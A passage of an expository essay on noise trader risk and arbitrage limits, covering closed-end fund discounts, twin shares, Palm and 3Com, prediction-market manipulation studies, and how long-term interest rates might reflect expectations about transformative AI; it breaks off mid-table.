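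It may still explain why so many funds were far from the average. At one point, $100 would have bought $166.50 of one fund's assets. Flynn found that about 8.4 percent of the gap between a fund's discount and its normal level closed each month. At that rate, about half of a gap is left after eight months and about a third after a year.

Flynn then calculated what an arbitrageur would have earned by buying funds and selling their portfolios short, after adjusting for standard measures of risk. Funds with discounts of 0 to 5 percent earned nothing, while those with discounts of 25 to 30 percent earned an extra 2.12 percent a month. Trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices also roughly doubled as funds moved away from their normal discounts, which he took as a sign that noise traders were more active in those funds.

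Flynn concluded that the extra return was a reward for noise trader risk. This is plausible, but he reached it by elimination, and the joint-hypothesis problem applies to any return that standard risk measures leave unexplained. The wider gap between buying and selling prices also costs arbitrageurs money. The extra return remained even after Flynn allowed for movements in discounts that all funds shared. Arbitrageurs in the 1990 model would diversify away the remaining risk, so his result fits better with Shleifer and Vishny's specialists, who have too few positions to diversify.

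Researchers have also disputed whether the shared movements matter beyond closed-end funds. In *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle* (1991), Charles Lee, Shleifer and Richard Thaler argued that discounts measure the mood of individual investors, who tend to own both closed-end funds and the shares of small companies. They found that discounts narrowed when small companies' shares did well, and that new funds appeared when older ones sold at a premium or a small discount. Nai-Fu Chen, Raymond Kan and Merton Miller countered in 1993 that the link with small companies was too weak for discounts to serve as an index of sentiment. Chopra, Lee and colleagues defended the original claim in *Yes, Discounts on Closed-End Funds Are a Sentiment Index* (1993). The answer matters for the 1990 model because its discount nearly disappears if moods about funds are unrelated to moods about anything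 else.

Jeffrey Pontiff had a simpler account of why discounts last. In a 1996 study of 53 American funds, he found larger gaps between price and asset value where arbitrage was more expensive: when interest rates were high, when a fund's portfolio was hard to copy, and when the fund paid small dividends. Dividends help arbitrageurs because someone who buys assets at 80 cents on the dollar receives the full dollar for any part the fund pays out. These costs can explain why arbitrageurs don't close a gap, but not why it appears in the first place.

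### Twin shares

Royal Dutch, in the Netherlands, and Shell, in Britain, combined their businesses in 1907 but kept separate shares. Royal Dutch's shareholders were entitled to 60 percent of the group's payments and Shell's to 40 percent, so Royal Dutch should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. Between 1980 and 2002, the actual ratio differed from 1.5 by an average of 10 percent. At different times, Royal Dutch was more than 30 percent too cheap and more than 20 percent too expensive relative to Shell.

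de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, found large gaps in all twelve companies of this kind that had existed for at least a year in that period. Every pair was out of line by more than 15 percent at some point. These were mostly large companies whose shares were easy to trade and to sell short.

Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, tested rational explanations for such gaps, including voting rights, exchange rates, the timing of dividends and differences in the parent companies' spending. Only taxes explained any of the facts, and they didn't explain all of them. Where the shares trade does predict the gaps. De Jong and colleagues estimate that Royal Dutch gained about 0.35 percent on Shell when the Dutch market rose by 1 percent, and lost about 0.5 percent when the British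 market rose by the same amount. Investors in each country seem to have treated the local twin as a local share, although both twins owned the same oil business.

This looks like noise trading in which investors in each country share an error, the national mood. Froot and Dabora also allowed that investors might be rational and that something other than trading costs might separate the markets, such as conflicts of interest between fund managers and their clients. That could explain why a Dutch pension fund might not buy Shell, but hedge funds could trade both shares and still didn't close the gap.

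The trade was difficult because the two shares could not be exchanged for each other and their prices did not have to meet by any set date. In January 1980, one of the twin shares of Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch company, was about 10 percent too cheap. An arbitrageur who bought it and sold the other twin short would have seen the gap reach 39 percent in August 1981 and would have waited until May 1983 for it to shrink to half its original size. With $100 on each side of the trade, she would have been down about $29 in August 1981, and American margin rules would have required her to put up $100 of her own money.

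De Jong and colleagues simulated a trading strategy for all twelve pairs. It opened a position when a gap reached 10 percent and closed it when the gap fell to 5 percent or the arbitrageur ran out of time. The returns account for trading costs and lenders' demands for more collateral.

| Longest time she could wait | Positions | Positions that lost money | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|---|
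| 1 month | 288 | 140 | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 57 | 1.06% |
| 1 year | 127 | 11 | 1.18% |
| No limit | 112 | 0 | 1.24% |

An arbitrageur who had to close after a month lost money almost half the time, while one who could wait indefinitely never did. The last row somewhat overstates the benefit of waiting, because the simulation ignored positions that were still open when the data ended, and the others closed only once the gap had narrowed. One of those took about five years to close, and under a stricter rule that waited for the gap to fall to 1 percent, the longest took almost nine. Returns were about a third more volatile than the American stock market's, even though every purchase was matched by a short sale.

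In 1997, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bet that the mispricing between Royal Dutch and Shell shares, then about 8 percent, would shrink. In 1998, heavy losses on other trades forced it to close the position when the mispricing was around 20 percent.

Six of the pairs announced between 1996 and 2000 that they would merge their two shares, and in all six the prices moved sharply toward each other around the announcement. The businesses and the cost of selling short had not changed, but arbitrageurs now knew roughly when they would be paid. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases for noise trader risk rather than some other obstacle.

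Publicity did much less to close the gaps. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examples of Dual Listed Companies and Puzzles in Their Pricing* (2003) extends Froot and Dabora's data, which stopped in 1995. The average gap between Royal Dutch and Shell fell from 9.5 percent in the earlier data to 8.5 percent between 1996 and 2002, while Unilever's rose from 8.9 to 9.6 percent. Royal Dutch and Shell became one company in July 2005.

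### Palm and 3Com

In March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm, its hand-held computer subsidiary, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so the Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth $145. But a 3Com share cost only $81.81. These prices implied that everything else 3Com owned was worth minus $63 a share, even though 3Com had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

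Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, point out that the mispricing of 3Com relative to its subsidiary Palm was public knowledge. The *Wall Street Journal* ran two articles about it the day after Palm's shares began trading. Yet the prices remained inconsistent for more than two months, until the tax authorities approved 3Com's plan to distribute its Palm shares and 3Com announced a date for doing so. Lamont and Thaler found eighteen similar share sales between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them the market at some point clearly valued the parent company at less than its stake in the subsidiary.

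The mispricing of Palm and 3Com is a larger and more obvious error than any of the twin-share gaps, but it is weaker evidence for noise trader risk. Anyone who bought 3Com and sold Palm short only had to wait a few months for the distribution, after which the rest of 3Com could not be worth less than zero. Palm's price might rise further in the meantime, or 3Com might cancel the distribution (Viacom delayed its separation from Blockbuster). Lamont and Thaler considered these risks small compared with the difficulty of selling Palm short at all.

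Only 5 percent of Palm's shares were in public hands, many of them held by small investors whose brokers weren't set up to lend them to short sellers. Option prices give an idea of how scarce borrowable shares were. By combining options and a loan, a trader could create a position that behaved like a short sale of Palm until November. On March 17, Palm's shares cost $55.25, but the effective selling price through options was only $39.12, a difference equivalent to paying 147 percent a year to sell short. The highest lending fee on record for Palm was 35 percent a year, so much of the problem must have been the difficulty of finding shares to borrow and the risk that their owner would ask for them back.

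As more Palm shares became available to borrow, short sellers sold them and the gap shrank. By July, they had sold 147.6 percent of the shares in public hands, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it again.

In the 1990 model, if an asset's final payment is certain, the two sides want to make infinite bets against each other. In Palm's case, the bets were limited because the pessimists ran out of shares to borrow. The overpricing also required investors willing to pay too much for Palm, and the owners of $2.5 billion of its shares were willing to do so. Palm is therefore good evidence that noise traders exist and can set a price, and that short-sale costs can keep others from correcting their mistakes. Noise trader risk probably played a minor part.

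The Palm case also shows the difference between the two meanings of market efficiency. Almost nobody could make money from Palm's price, so the market may have been efficient by Fama's 1991 definition, which allows for errors within the cost of trading. Lamont and Thaler call this "market efficiency with very wrong prices".

### Bitcoin companies and private shares

Gaps of this kind have kept appearing. The Grayscale Bitcoin Trust held only bitcoin, yet at the end of 2022 its shares traded at little more than half the value of its coins. Investors couldn't redeem their shares. In January 2024 the trust became an exchange-traded fund, which allows large dealers to redeem shares, and the discount nearly vanished. De Long and colleagues expected this pattern when a closed-end fund opens.

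Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund that owns stakes in private companies such as SpaceX and OpenAI, listed in New York in March 2024. Within two weeks its shares briefly sold for more than $100, about twenty times its last published net asset value of $4.84 per share. Private shares have no market price, so the published figure may have been out of date, but it was very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of twenty. An arbitrageur couldn't easily buy the private shares to hedge a short sale, and the premium didn't have to disappear by any particular date.

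Strategy, a software company formerly called MicroStrategy, is a clearer case because anyone can buy the bitcoin that makes up most of its value. In November 2024, its shares were worth more than three times its bitcoin. The short seller Jim Chanos announced in May 2025 that he was selling the shares and buying bitcoin, and he closed the trade that November, after most of the premium had disappeared. By the end of the year, the shares were worth less than the bitcoin, though the company also had lenders and preferred shareholders to pay.

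Part of the premium could sustain itself for a while. If a company's shares sell for twice the value of its bitcoin, and it issues 10 percent more shares to buy bitcoin, its holdings grow by 20 percent and each share is backed by about 9 percent more bitcoin. But that gain comes from new buyers, who pay $2 for $1 of bitcoin, so it lasts only while such buyers keep arriving. Many other companies copied the idea in 2025, much as the 1990 paper predicted that entrepreneurs would start new funds when existing ones sold at a premium.

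Chanos's bet had no fixed end date, yet he won it in about six months, which supports the case for arbitrage. But he started well after the peak. Someone who had made the same trade when the shares were worth twice the bitcoin would have seen the ratio pass three before it fell.

### The price of the whole market

The 1990 model is mainly about the stock market as a whole, which has no twin security to compare prices with, so De Long and colleagues relied on less direct evidence that prices move too much. In 1981, Robert Shiller had compared American share prices with the dividends that companies later paid, and concluded that the prices varied far more than the dividends could justify. Critics attacked his statistics, and De Long and colleagues thought a 1984 study by Richard Roll was more clear-cut. Roll studied orange juice futures, whose value depends mainly on the weather in Florida,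 and found that weather news explained only part of their price movements.

If prices overshoot, they should later move back toward fair value. By 1990, several studies had found that share returns over long periods tended to reverse, and that high prices relative to dividends or earnings predicted poor returns. Fama co-wrote two of these studies, and both sides of the debate over mispricing came to accept the pattern but disagreed about its cause.

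De Long and Shiller think investors make mistakes, while Fama and John Cochrane think the return investors require for bearing risk changes over time. In Fama and Cochrane's account, prices are low in bad times because people are then less willing to take risks, and later returns are high because they compensate those who did.

Small changes in the return investors require can have large effects on share prices. Suppose a share is about to pay a dividend of $3, which will then grow by 2 percent a year. If investors require 5 percent a year, the share is worth $3/(0.05 − 0.02), or $100. If they require 4 percent, it is worth $150. Economists who see only the price can't tell whether investors have become calmer about risk or too optimistic about dividends. Even a perfect measurement of the extra return on shares wouldn't tell them which, because investors in the 1990 model also earn a premium,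 for bearing noise trader risk.

In Equitable Growth's *Noise Trading, Bubbles, and Excess Stock Market Volatility* (2014), De Long roughly estimated fundamental value as 20 times companies' average earnings over the previous ten years. American share prices matched this estimate in 1996, were double it in 2000, and matched it again in 2003. He found it absurd that the whole population's attitude to risk could have changed so much and then changed back.

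He also estimated that such gaps have a half-life of about ten years, and calculated that a rational investor in 2000 should have expected shares to return 5 percent minus 10 percent over the next year. Both figures are too large. With a ten-year half-life, a price at twice fundamental value should fall by about 3 to 5 percent relative to that value in the first year, and shares at that price earn 2.5 percent, so the expected return is about −1 or −2 percent. His conclusion still holds, because in 2000 an investor could buy American government bonds that paid about 4 percent a year more than inflation. A taste for risk can explain why people accept a small premium over bonds for holding shares, but it can't easily explain why they would accept a negative one.

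Cochrane has a better reply than De Long allowed for. In a model he and John Campbell published in 1999, people care about how far their spending is above the level they are used to. When a recession brings their spending close to that level, they become much more afraid of losses, though their underlying tastes have not changed. This fits the fall in share prices during a deep recession such as that of 2008. It fits 2000 to 2002 less well, because the recession then was mild and consumer spending hardly fell. Robert Barro has proposed that a sudden fear of economic disaster can explain big falls in the market, but his explanation has the same difficulty with those years.

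Another way to test the two theories is to ask investors what they expect. If Fama and Cochrane are right, investors should know that returns will be low when prices are high. Robin Greenwood and Shleifer collected six sets of survey data and found that after shares had done well, investors expected them to keep doing well, but returns then tended to be poor. Cochrane suggested that people answering such surveys may give more weight to outcomes in which money would matter more to them, so that their answers mix beliefs with attitudes to risk. De Long replied that only about one in five of the graduate students he taught could use that concept. I doubt that people answering surveys reason so subtly, and the surveys are probably the best evidence that mistaken beliefs cause some of the swings in prices.

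De Long and Shleifer used closed-end funds to estimate how overpriced American shares were in 1929, and noted that Peter Rappoport and Eugene White had reached a similar estimate from the interest rates on loans to share buyers. If lenders were indifferent to risk, those rates implied that banks thought the market was overvalued by half. Cautious lenders would have charged high rates even if they thought the overvaluation was smaller, so this estimate is probably too high.

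If the swings are mistakes, they last long enough to matter for the 1990 model. With a half-life of ten years, about 93 percent of a gap remains after a year, compared with 35 percent for Flynn's closed-end funds. The earlier calculation with persistent errors assumed that 90 percent of an error remained from one period to the next. If a period is a year, that figure is reasonable for the stock market but much too high for closed-end funds.

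### The equity premium

De Long and colleagues also applied their model to the equity premium, the extra return that shares have earned over safe assets. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had shown that American shares returned about 8 percent a year over several decades, while safe bonds returned roughly nothing after inflation. In standard models, investors would have to be implausibly afraid of risk to demand such a large premium. The noise-trader model gives them another reason to demand one, because shares also carry noise trader risk.

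In the worked example, though, the unsafe asset yields only 1.7 percentage points more than the safe one, and even that requires a γ of 150. A premium of 8 points would require an average price of about 0.56 and a γ of about 330, which replaces one implausible level of risk aversion with another. If 90 percent of each error persists, a γ of about 11 is enough, which is still high but no longer absurd.

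De Long and colleagues suggested that the premium is also a sign that noise traders earn more than rational investors. In the model, noise traders can earn more only if the asset is underpriced on average, but underpricing doesn't guarantee that they will. In the version with persistent errors and a γ of 11, they earn slightly less despite the 8-point premium. Dividend risk, fear of disasters and noise trader risk could all produce a high return on shares, so the premium is weak evidence for any one of them.

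### Cheap shares, expensive shares and a less efficient market

Shares in individual companies that are cheap relative to book value have historically earned more than expensive ones, and here too economists disagree about whether investors underprice them or they are riskier. Daniel and Hirshleifer argue that risk can't be the only reason, because an investor who traded on several such patterns at once would have earned more than any plausible dislike of risk can explain.

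Cliff Asness, who co-founded the investment firm AQR, argued in 2024 that markets have become worse at pricing shares relative to each other over the past few decades. His main evidence is the valuation gap between expensive and cheap companies, which became extremely wide in the internet bubble and even wider around 2020. He considered index funds and very low interest rates as possible causes, but mainly blamed social media and constant, game-like trading by phone, which may make it easier for many people to share the same mistake.

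A wide valuation gap could also be correct, if the expensive companies have much better prospects. Asness has tried to allow for this by comparing companies within the same industry, which helps but doesn't remove the joint-hypothesis problem. AQR also sells strategies that buy cheap shares, and those strategies did badly in the late 2010s, so he has an interest in concluding that prices were wrong. His practical advice follows from the 1990 model whether or not he is right about the trend. If errors are larger and last longer, betting against them should earn more in the end, but fewer investors will be able to wait.

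## Hanson's case that noise traders make betting markets more accurate

In the stock-market cases, noise traders pushed prices away from value, and better-informed traders could not always afford to push them back. Robin Hanson expects noise traders to make prices more accurate in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay according to whether a stated event happens. Noise traders lose money on average, and the chance to win that money gives other people a reason to learn more about the event. Hanson's argument builds on Kyle's 1985 model, in which random orders conceal an insider's orders.

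### How noise pays for information

Suppose a contract pays $1 for every thousand printers a company sells this quarter. Everyone expects it to pay $50, with a standard deviation of $10. Noise traders are as likely to buy as to sell, and the standard deviation of their total order is 100 contracts. One insider knows the sales figure. Market makers see only the total of all orders and raise the price by λ for each contract that people buy.

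In Kyle's one-period model, an insider who buys x contracts expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, where p₀ is the $50 that everyone expected at the start. His expected profit is therefore

(v − p₀ − λx)x

where v is what the contract will really pay. This is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which is why his order moves the price halfway from p₀ to v. Kyle's formula for λ, σᵥ/(2σᵤ), gives 5 cents here. If the contract will pay $60, the insider buys 100 and the price rises to $55 on average. Over all possible sales figures, his average profit is σᵤσᵥ/2, or $500, and it all comes from noise traders.

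If the noise orders vary twice as much, the insider's average profit doubles to $1,000, but the price is just as accurate. In both cases, trading halves the uncertainty about the contract's value, measured as variance.

Extra noise therefore has no effect on accuracy in this model until the insider's profit attracts competitors, when it begins to help. Suppose anyone can learn the sales figure by spending $250 on research. If N traders do so, then by Kyle's reasoning each earns an average profit of σᵤσᵥ/(√N(N + 1)) before the cost of research, and traders keep entering until the next one would lose money.

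| Standard deviation of noise orders | Traders who do the research | Typical pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 contracts | 0 | $10.00 |
| 100 | 1 | $7.07 |
| 200 | 3 | $5.00 |
| 400 | 5 | $4.08 |
| 1,000 | 11 | $2.89 |

With very little noise trading, nobody does the research and the price contains no new information. As noise trading increases, more traders learn the sales figure, and competition among them brings the price closer to it.

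Overconfidence can also increase research. In *Arrogance as Virtue*, Hanson cites a model by Ko and Huang in which overconfident investors spend too much on information, which usually makes prices more accurate. Ko and Huang add that this holds only if investors are not too overconfident.

### A manipulator with an unknown target

The journalist Matthew Yglesias doubted that betting markets could settle arguments about climate change, because polluters might willingly lose money in them if a misleading price helped block legislation. Hanson answered in *Rah Price Manipulators* that such people would make the price more accurate. He regards manipulators as noise traders, since their trades have nothing to do with what the contract is worth.

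Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added a manipulator to a model like Kyle's. He wants trading profits, but he also wants the price to hit a target, and his dislike of missing it grows with the square of the gap between the two. The other traders don't know his target. Hanson and Oprea found that his average target has no effect on prices, while greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes being informed more profitable. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumed that traders are indifferent to risk and choose how much effort to put into gathering information.

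The printer contract illustrates both results. At first, the noise orders have a standard deviation of 100 contracts and one trader has done the research. If a manager at the company buys 300 contracts and nobody suspects it, he raises the price by $15.

Suppose instead that traders know about the manager and expect him to buy 300 contracts, with a standard deviation of 300. Market makers ignore the first 300 contracts, so he doesn't move the price if he buys exactly that many. The unpredictable part of his order adds to the noise, whose standard deviation rises to about 316. Three more traders now find the research worthwhile, and the typical pricing error falls from $7.07 to $4.47. The manager raises the price by about $3.80 if he buys 600 contracts, and it falls by the same amount if he buys none, because market makers mistake his absence for someone else's informed selling.

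Hanson uses this distinction to explain why his claim sounds wrong to many people. After the fact, with everyone else's behavior fixed, a manipulator who buys more raises the price. But the possibility of manipulation makes the price more accurate when judged before the fact, averaging over everything the manipulator might want and everything others might know. Hanson acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed, because the theory rests on assumptions and the experiments don't cover every case.

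One of those assumptions is that the manipulator's trades carry no information. A real manager would probably know something about printer sales. Chen, Gao and colleagues analysed informed traders who may also have an outside reason to want a particular price. If that reason is strong enough and others are unsure whether it exists, a trader with bad news may trade exactly as she would with good news. The price then doesn't reflect what she knows. So uncertainty about motives, which makes prices more accurate when the manipulator is ignorant, can make them less accurate when he is the best-informed trader.

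### Laboratory tests

In an experiment that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, traders received private clues about an asset's value, and some of them earned a bonus for a higher price. These manipulators offered more for the asset, but the other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they would trade, and the manipulation did not make prices less accurate.

In a second experiment, described in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) asked observers with no information of their own to forecast an asset's value from the market. Prices reflected only part of what traders knew, but they still improved the observers' forecasts considerably. The researchers then gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast. Those traders tried to manipulate the price, but the researchers found no evidence that the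 forecasts got worse.

These results support the claim that other traders can correct for manipulation, but they are not evidence that manipulation makes prices more accurate. In Hanson and Oprea's model, accuracy improves because traders respond to manipulators by doing more research. Traders in these experiments could not do that, because the experimenters gave them their information.

In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that manipulators could destroy a market's ability to combine traders' information and mislead the people who used its price to make forecasts. These manipulators had plenty of money and cared only about misleading the forecasters. Porter worked on all three experiments, so a difference in method between rival laboratories probably doesn't explain why the results differ. The manipulators' funding and single aim probably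 matter more. Traders who bet against a manipulator can run out of money in a laboratory, but not in Kyle's model.

### Random bets on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test outside the laboratory. They used Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write. At the time, users could donate their winnings to charity at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet enough on "yes" to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bet enough on "no" to lower it by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone.

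The bets opened a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have vanished.

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Prices corrected faster in busier markets. In markets with an above-median number of traders, a third of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17 percent in the rest. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, 47 percent of the gap closed, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Traders who can look up another estimate have less reason to treat a price change as new information.

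A follow-up on 110 markets that used money redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results over a week. The shifts there were 4 points, and the average bet cost $15.72.

Hanson has cited a 1998 field experiment by Colin Camerer in which large bets on racehorses had no lasting effect on the odds. But Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place. Bets on horse races also settle the same day.

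The Manifold result is strong evidence that random trades can move a betting price for months, but weaker evidence against Hanson. First, Rasooly and Rozzi measured how single, unexpected bets affected prices afterward, and Hanson never denied that such bets have an effect. Second, the money at stake was tiny. They skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units to shift, so no bet in the main experiment was worth more than $2. In a market priced near 50 percent, someone who recognised the error and fully reversed it could expect to gain about 10 cents. That is too little to motivate much research, and Hanson's mechanism works only if noise traders lose enough to pay for it.

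Still, many real prediction markets are small. The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average when Rasooly and Rozzi bet on them, and people quote prices from markets like these as forecasts.

### Markets for elite forecasters only

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found that removing the weakest forecasters from a market can make it more accurate. If noise traders help a market, removing those forecasters should make it less accurate. The paper's data came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each season, the project gave elite status to the top 2 percent of forecasters in each group. In the final season, 122 elite forecasters traded in one play-money market and 404 others traded in another, on the same 136 questions.

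The researchers scored each market by its squared error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The elite market scored 0.173, 20 percent better than the larger market's 0.215. On yes-or-no questions, that is roughly the difference between always giving the actual outcome a 71 percent probability and always giving it 67 percent. Polls that combined forecasters' stated probabilities showed a similar advantage for elites, and the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between polls and markets.

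Hanson discussed these findings in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* (2024). He accepted that a manager with a large pool of forecasters should probably use the best ones, and thought that limiting speculation to a tested elite might plausibly make stock prices more accurate too. But winning speculators get most of their profits from less skilled ones, so he worried that elites trading only with each other would compete for much less profit, and that accuracy would suffer unless somebody subsidized them. He also feared that whoever chose the elite would come under pressure to favor insiders. For public institutions, he still recommends letting as many people as possible trade.

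Elite traders in the tournament could win without weaker traders to win from, because its markets used an automated market maker that Hanson designed. The market maker always quotes a price and can lose money to traders who improve the forecast. With the project's settings, it could lose up to about $17,300 in play money on a yes-or-no question that opened at 50 percent, while each trader started with $10,000. Elite traders also had reasons other than winnings to make an effort, including public rankings. Atanasov and colleagues did not assign elite forecasters to markets or polls at random, but the gap between elite and ordinary crowds appeared in both.

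These results are compatible with Kyle's model, in which noise traders are valuable only because their losses pay for information. If a sponsor pays for the information instead, the market doesn't need noise traders. In the previous season, the researchers also randomly assigned forecasters to Hanson's kind of market or to one where people traded only with each other. Hanson's was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

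### What Hanson has written about the 1990 model

Hanson does not seem to have published a detailed response to the 1990 model, but he has cited it. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposed that voters should choose a nation's goals and betting markets should choose the policies to reach them. He defended the accuracy of speculative markets but allowed that long-term swings in the general level of prices may be an exception. He wrote that risk and delay do the most to discourage speculators from correcting these errors, and he cited De Long and colleagues for the point that irrational traders can earn higher returns, though not higher utility, by taking too much risk.

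He then gave two reasons not to abandon markets. First, long swings in the whole market are the hardest kind of error to distinguish from sensible reactions to news, as the dispute between Shiller and Fama illustrates. Second, no rival institution clearly does better. Some academics and reporters warned about the internet bubble, but so did some investors, and neither academia nor the press as a whole consistently predicted it.

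The second reason is a good argument for comparing markets with real alternatives, but it doesn't make a bubble price accurate. Hanson was less cautious in an earlier paper, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), where he observed that most people who play commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year, leaving the survivors to dominate. He challenged anyone who thought a market price was obviously wrong to take the free money. An arbitrageur who took up that challenge by buying the cheap Unilever share in January 1980 would have been right and still faced heavy losses the following year.

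### Where the two models differ

The models reach opposite conclusions mainly because noise affects a different kind of price in each. In the 1990 model, everyone knows that the asset pays r forever and is worth 1. Traders have nothing to research, so noise can only push the price away from the value sophisticated investors already know. In Kyle's model, the market makers don't know the asset's value at first. Noise lets informed traders profit, and their trades bring information into the price.

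| | Hanson and Oprea's model | The 1990 model |
|---|---|---|
| Informed traders' attitude to risk | Indifferent | Averse |
| What limits their bets | Their effect on the price | Fear of next period's price |
| Knowledge of value | Costly, so profits attract more of it | Free to everyone |
| Settlement | At the end of trading | Never |
| Noise traders' average bias | Others offset it completely | Moves the price |

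Kyle's result that noise does no harm depends on the insider being indifferent to risk. Suppose instead that the only informed trader in the printer market is about as cautious as someone with $2,500 and a relative risk aversion of 5. With a noise standard deviation of 100 contracts, trading removes about 34 percent of the uncertainty about value, compared with half when the insider is indifferent to risk. If the standard deviation rises to 1,000 contracts, trading removes only about 12 percent, because the insider can't predict the price he will pay and doesn't increase his orders in proportion to the noise.

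New informed traders can offset this by sharing the risk. In a 1980 model by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, cautious investors choose whether to pay for information. Extra noise attracts just enough new informed investors to keep the price as informative as before. This result is midway between Hanson's conclusion and the 1990 paper's.

Informed traders can borrow freely in both models. Hanson said explicitly in 2013 that his conclusion holds when other traders have enough capital. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs lack that capital, and they sell at the worst moment even though they are indifferent to risk. In the basic 1990 model, the number of sophisticated investors also can't grow in response to noise, since more noise traders means fewer sophisticated investors.

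A trader who thinks an event has a 60 percent chance can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, then hold it until it settles. If she can wait, it doesn't matter to her whether other people become more pessimistic in the meantime. She might lose the bet, but she faces no noise trader risk. The buyer in the 1990 model holds an asset that never settles, so she must always sell to someone whose mood she can't predict.

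However, settlement guarantees an accurate price only near the end. When Kyle let trading continue over many rounds, the insider released his information gradually to protect his profits. All of it reached the price by the end of trading, but half of the original uncertainty remained halfway through.

Noise traders in the 1990 model must share an error, because independent mistakes would cancel out. Shared errors are no problem in Kyle's model, where a crowd buying at once is just a large noise order. The models disagree more sharply about errors that everyone can predict. In the worked example of the 1990 model, an average bullishness of 0.02 raised the price by 0.10, because sophisticated investors wouldn't bet enough to offset it. In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator's average target doesn't affect the price, because traders who are indifferent to risk will sell him any quantity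 they expected him to buy.

The 1990 model also implies that noise trader risk should be small in most prediction markets. The risk arises only from errors that affect the whole market, because arbitrageurs can diversify away the rest. Someone who bets on a hundred unrelated questions faces little risk from shifts in sentiment about any one of them. The exception would be a group of contracts that all depend on the same opinion.

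### Short-lived noise and long-lived noise

The two arguments are compatible if noise improves accuracy only when it is short-lived. If price errors disappear within a day, informed traders can profit from them repeatedly, and the profits pay for research. If the errors take ten years to disappear, those traders will look for quicker gains elsewhere.

This is a good rule of thumb, but how much the duration of a mispricing matters depends on how long informed traders can wait and whether they know when they will be paid. The prices of twin shares, for example, converged once a merger announcement gave arbitrageurs an end date. A betting market can stay wrong until election day without hurting a trader who has the money to hold her position, and the longer the crowd stays wrong, the more she can buy at a good price.

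A distant settlement date is much less useful. A contract that is worth 60 cents and costs 50 offers an expected gain of 20 percent. That is an excellent return if the contract settles next week, but over ten years it is only about 1.8 percent a year, and a trader might earn more from a government bond unless the betting site pays interest. She could sell early if the price recovers, but then she again depends on other people's opinions.

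Long-dated markets also attract fewer noise traders. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* discusses an argument by Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish that prediction markets stay small because they appeal to neither savers nor gamblers. Savers avoid them because one trader's gain is another's loss, so after fees traders as a group lose money. Gamblers prefer quick results. In late March 2024, the betting exchange Betfair had taken £5,190 in bets on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on a single match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Even for the 2020 American presidential election, 42 percent of the betting came in the last week.

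Skilled traders then have only each other to trade with, and each has to worry that the other knows more. Whitaker and Mazlish think subsidies could help but doubt that many sponsors will pay for them, since anyone can read a public price for free.

Hanson's case is therefore strongest for questions that will settle soon, attract many casual bettors and reward research, in markets where informed traders have enough money to wait. A question that will take decades to settle has few casual bettors whose losses could pay for research, and anyone who does the research must wait a long time to be paid or sell their position to someone who is guessing.

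## What market prices can say about AI and its risks

Few people bet on questions that take decades to settle, but investors in some of the world's largest markets lend to governments for 30 years. In a January 2023 blog post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that these markets already reflect a forecast about AI, because long-term interest rates were low and would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They defined transformative AI narrowly, as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction.

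### Why both good and bad AI should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. Either way, fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to pay more. As a formula,

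r = b + θg + h

where b is impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Chow and colleagues set b at 1 percent and θ at 1. With no risk of extinction, the real rate is then 3 percent if growth is 2 percent and 31 percent if growth is 30 percent. With 2 percent growth and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, it is 8 percent. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or bonds were so badly mispriced that there was "easily $1 trillion lying on the table".

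Nobody knows the future growth rate, but we can calculate how much a chance of transformation would raise interest rates. Suppose extinction or extreme abundance would make a bond's final payment worthless to its owner. If the probability that either happens before the bond pays out in n years is p, the bond's price falls by a fraction p and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/n.

| Chance of transformation before the bond pays | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
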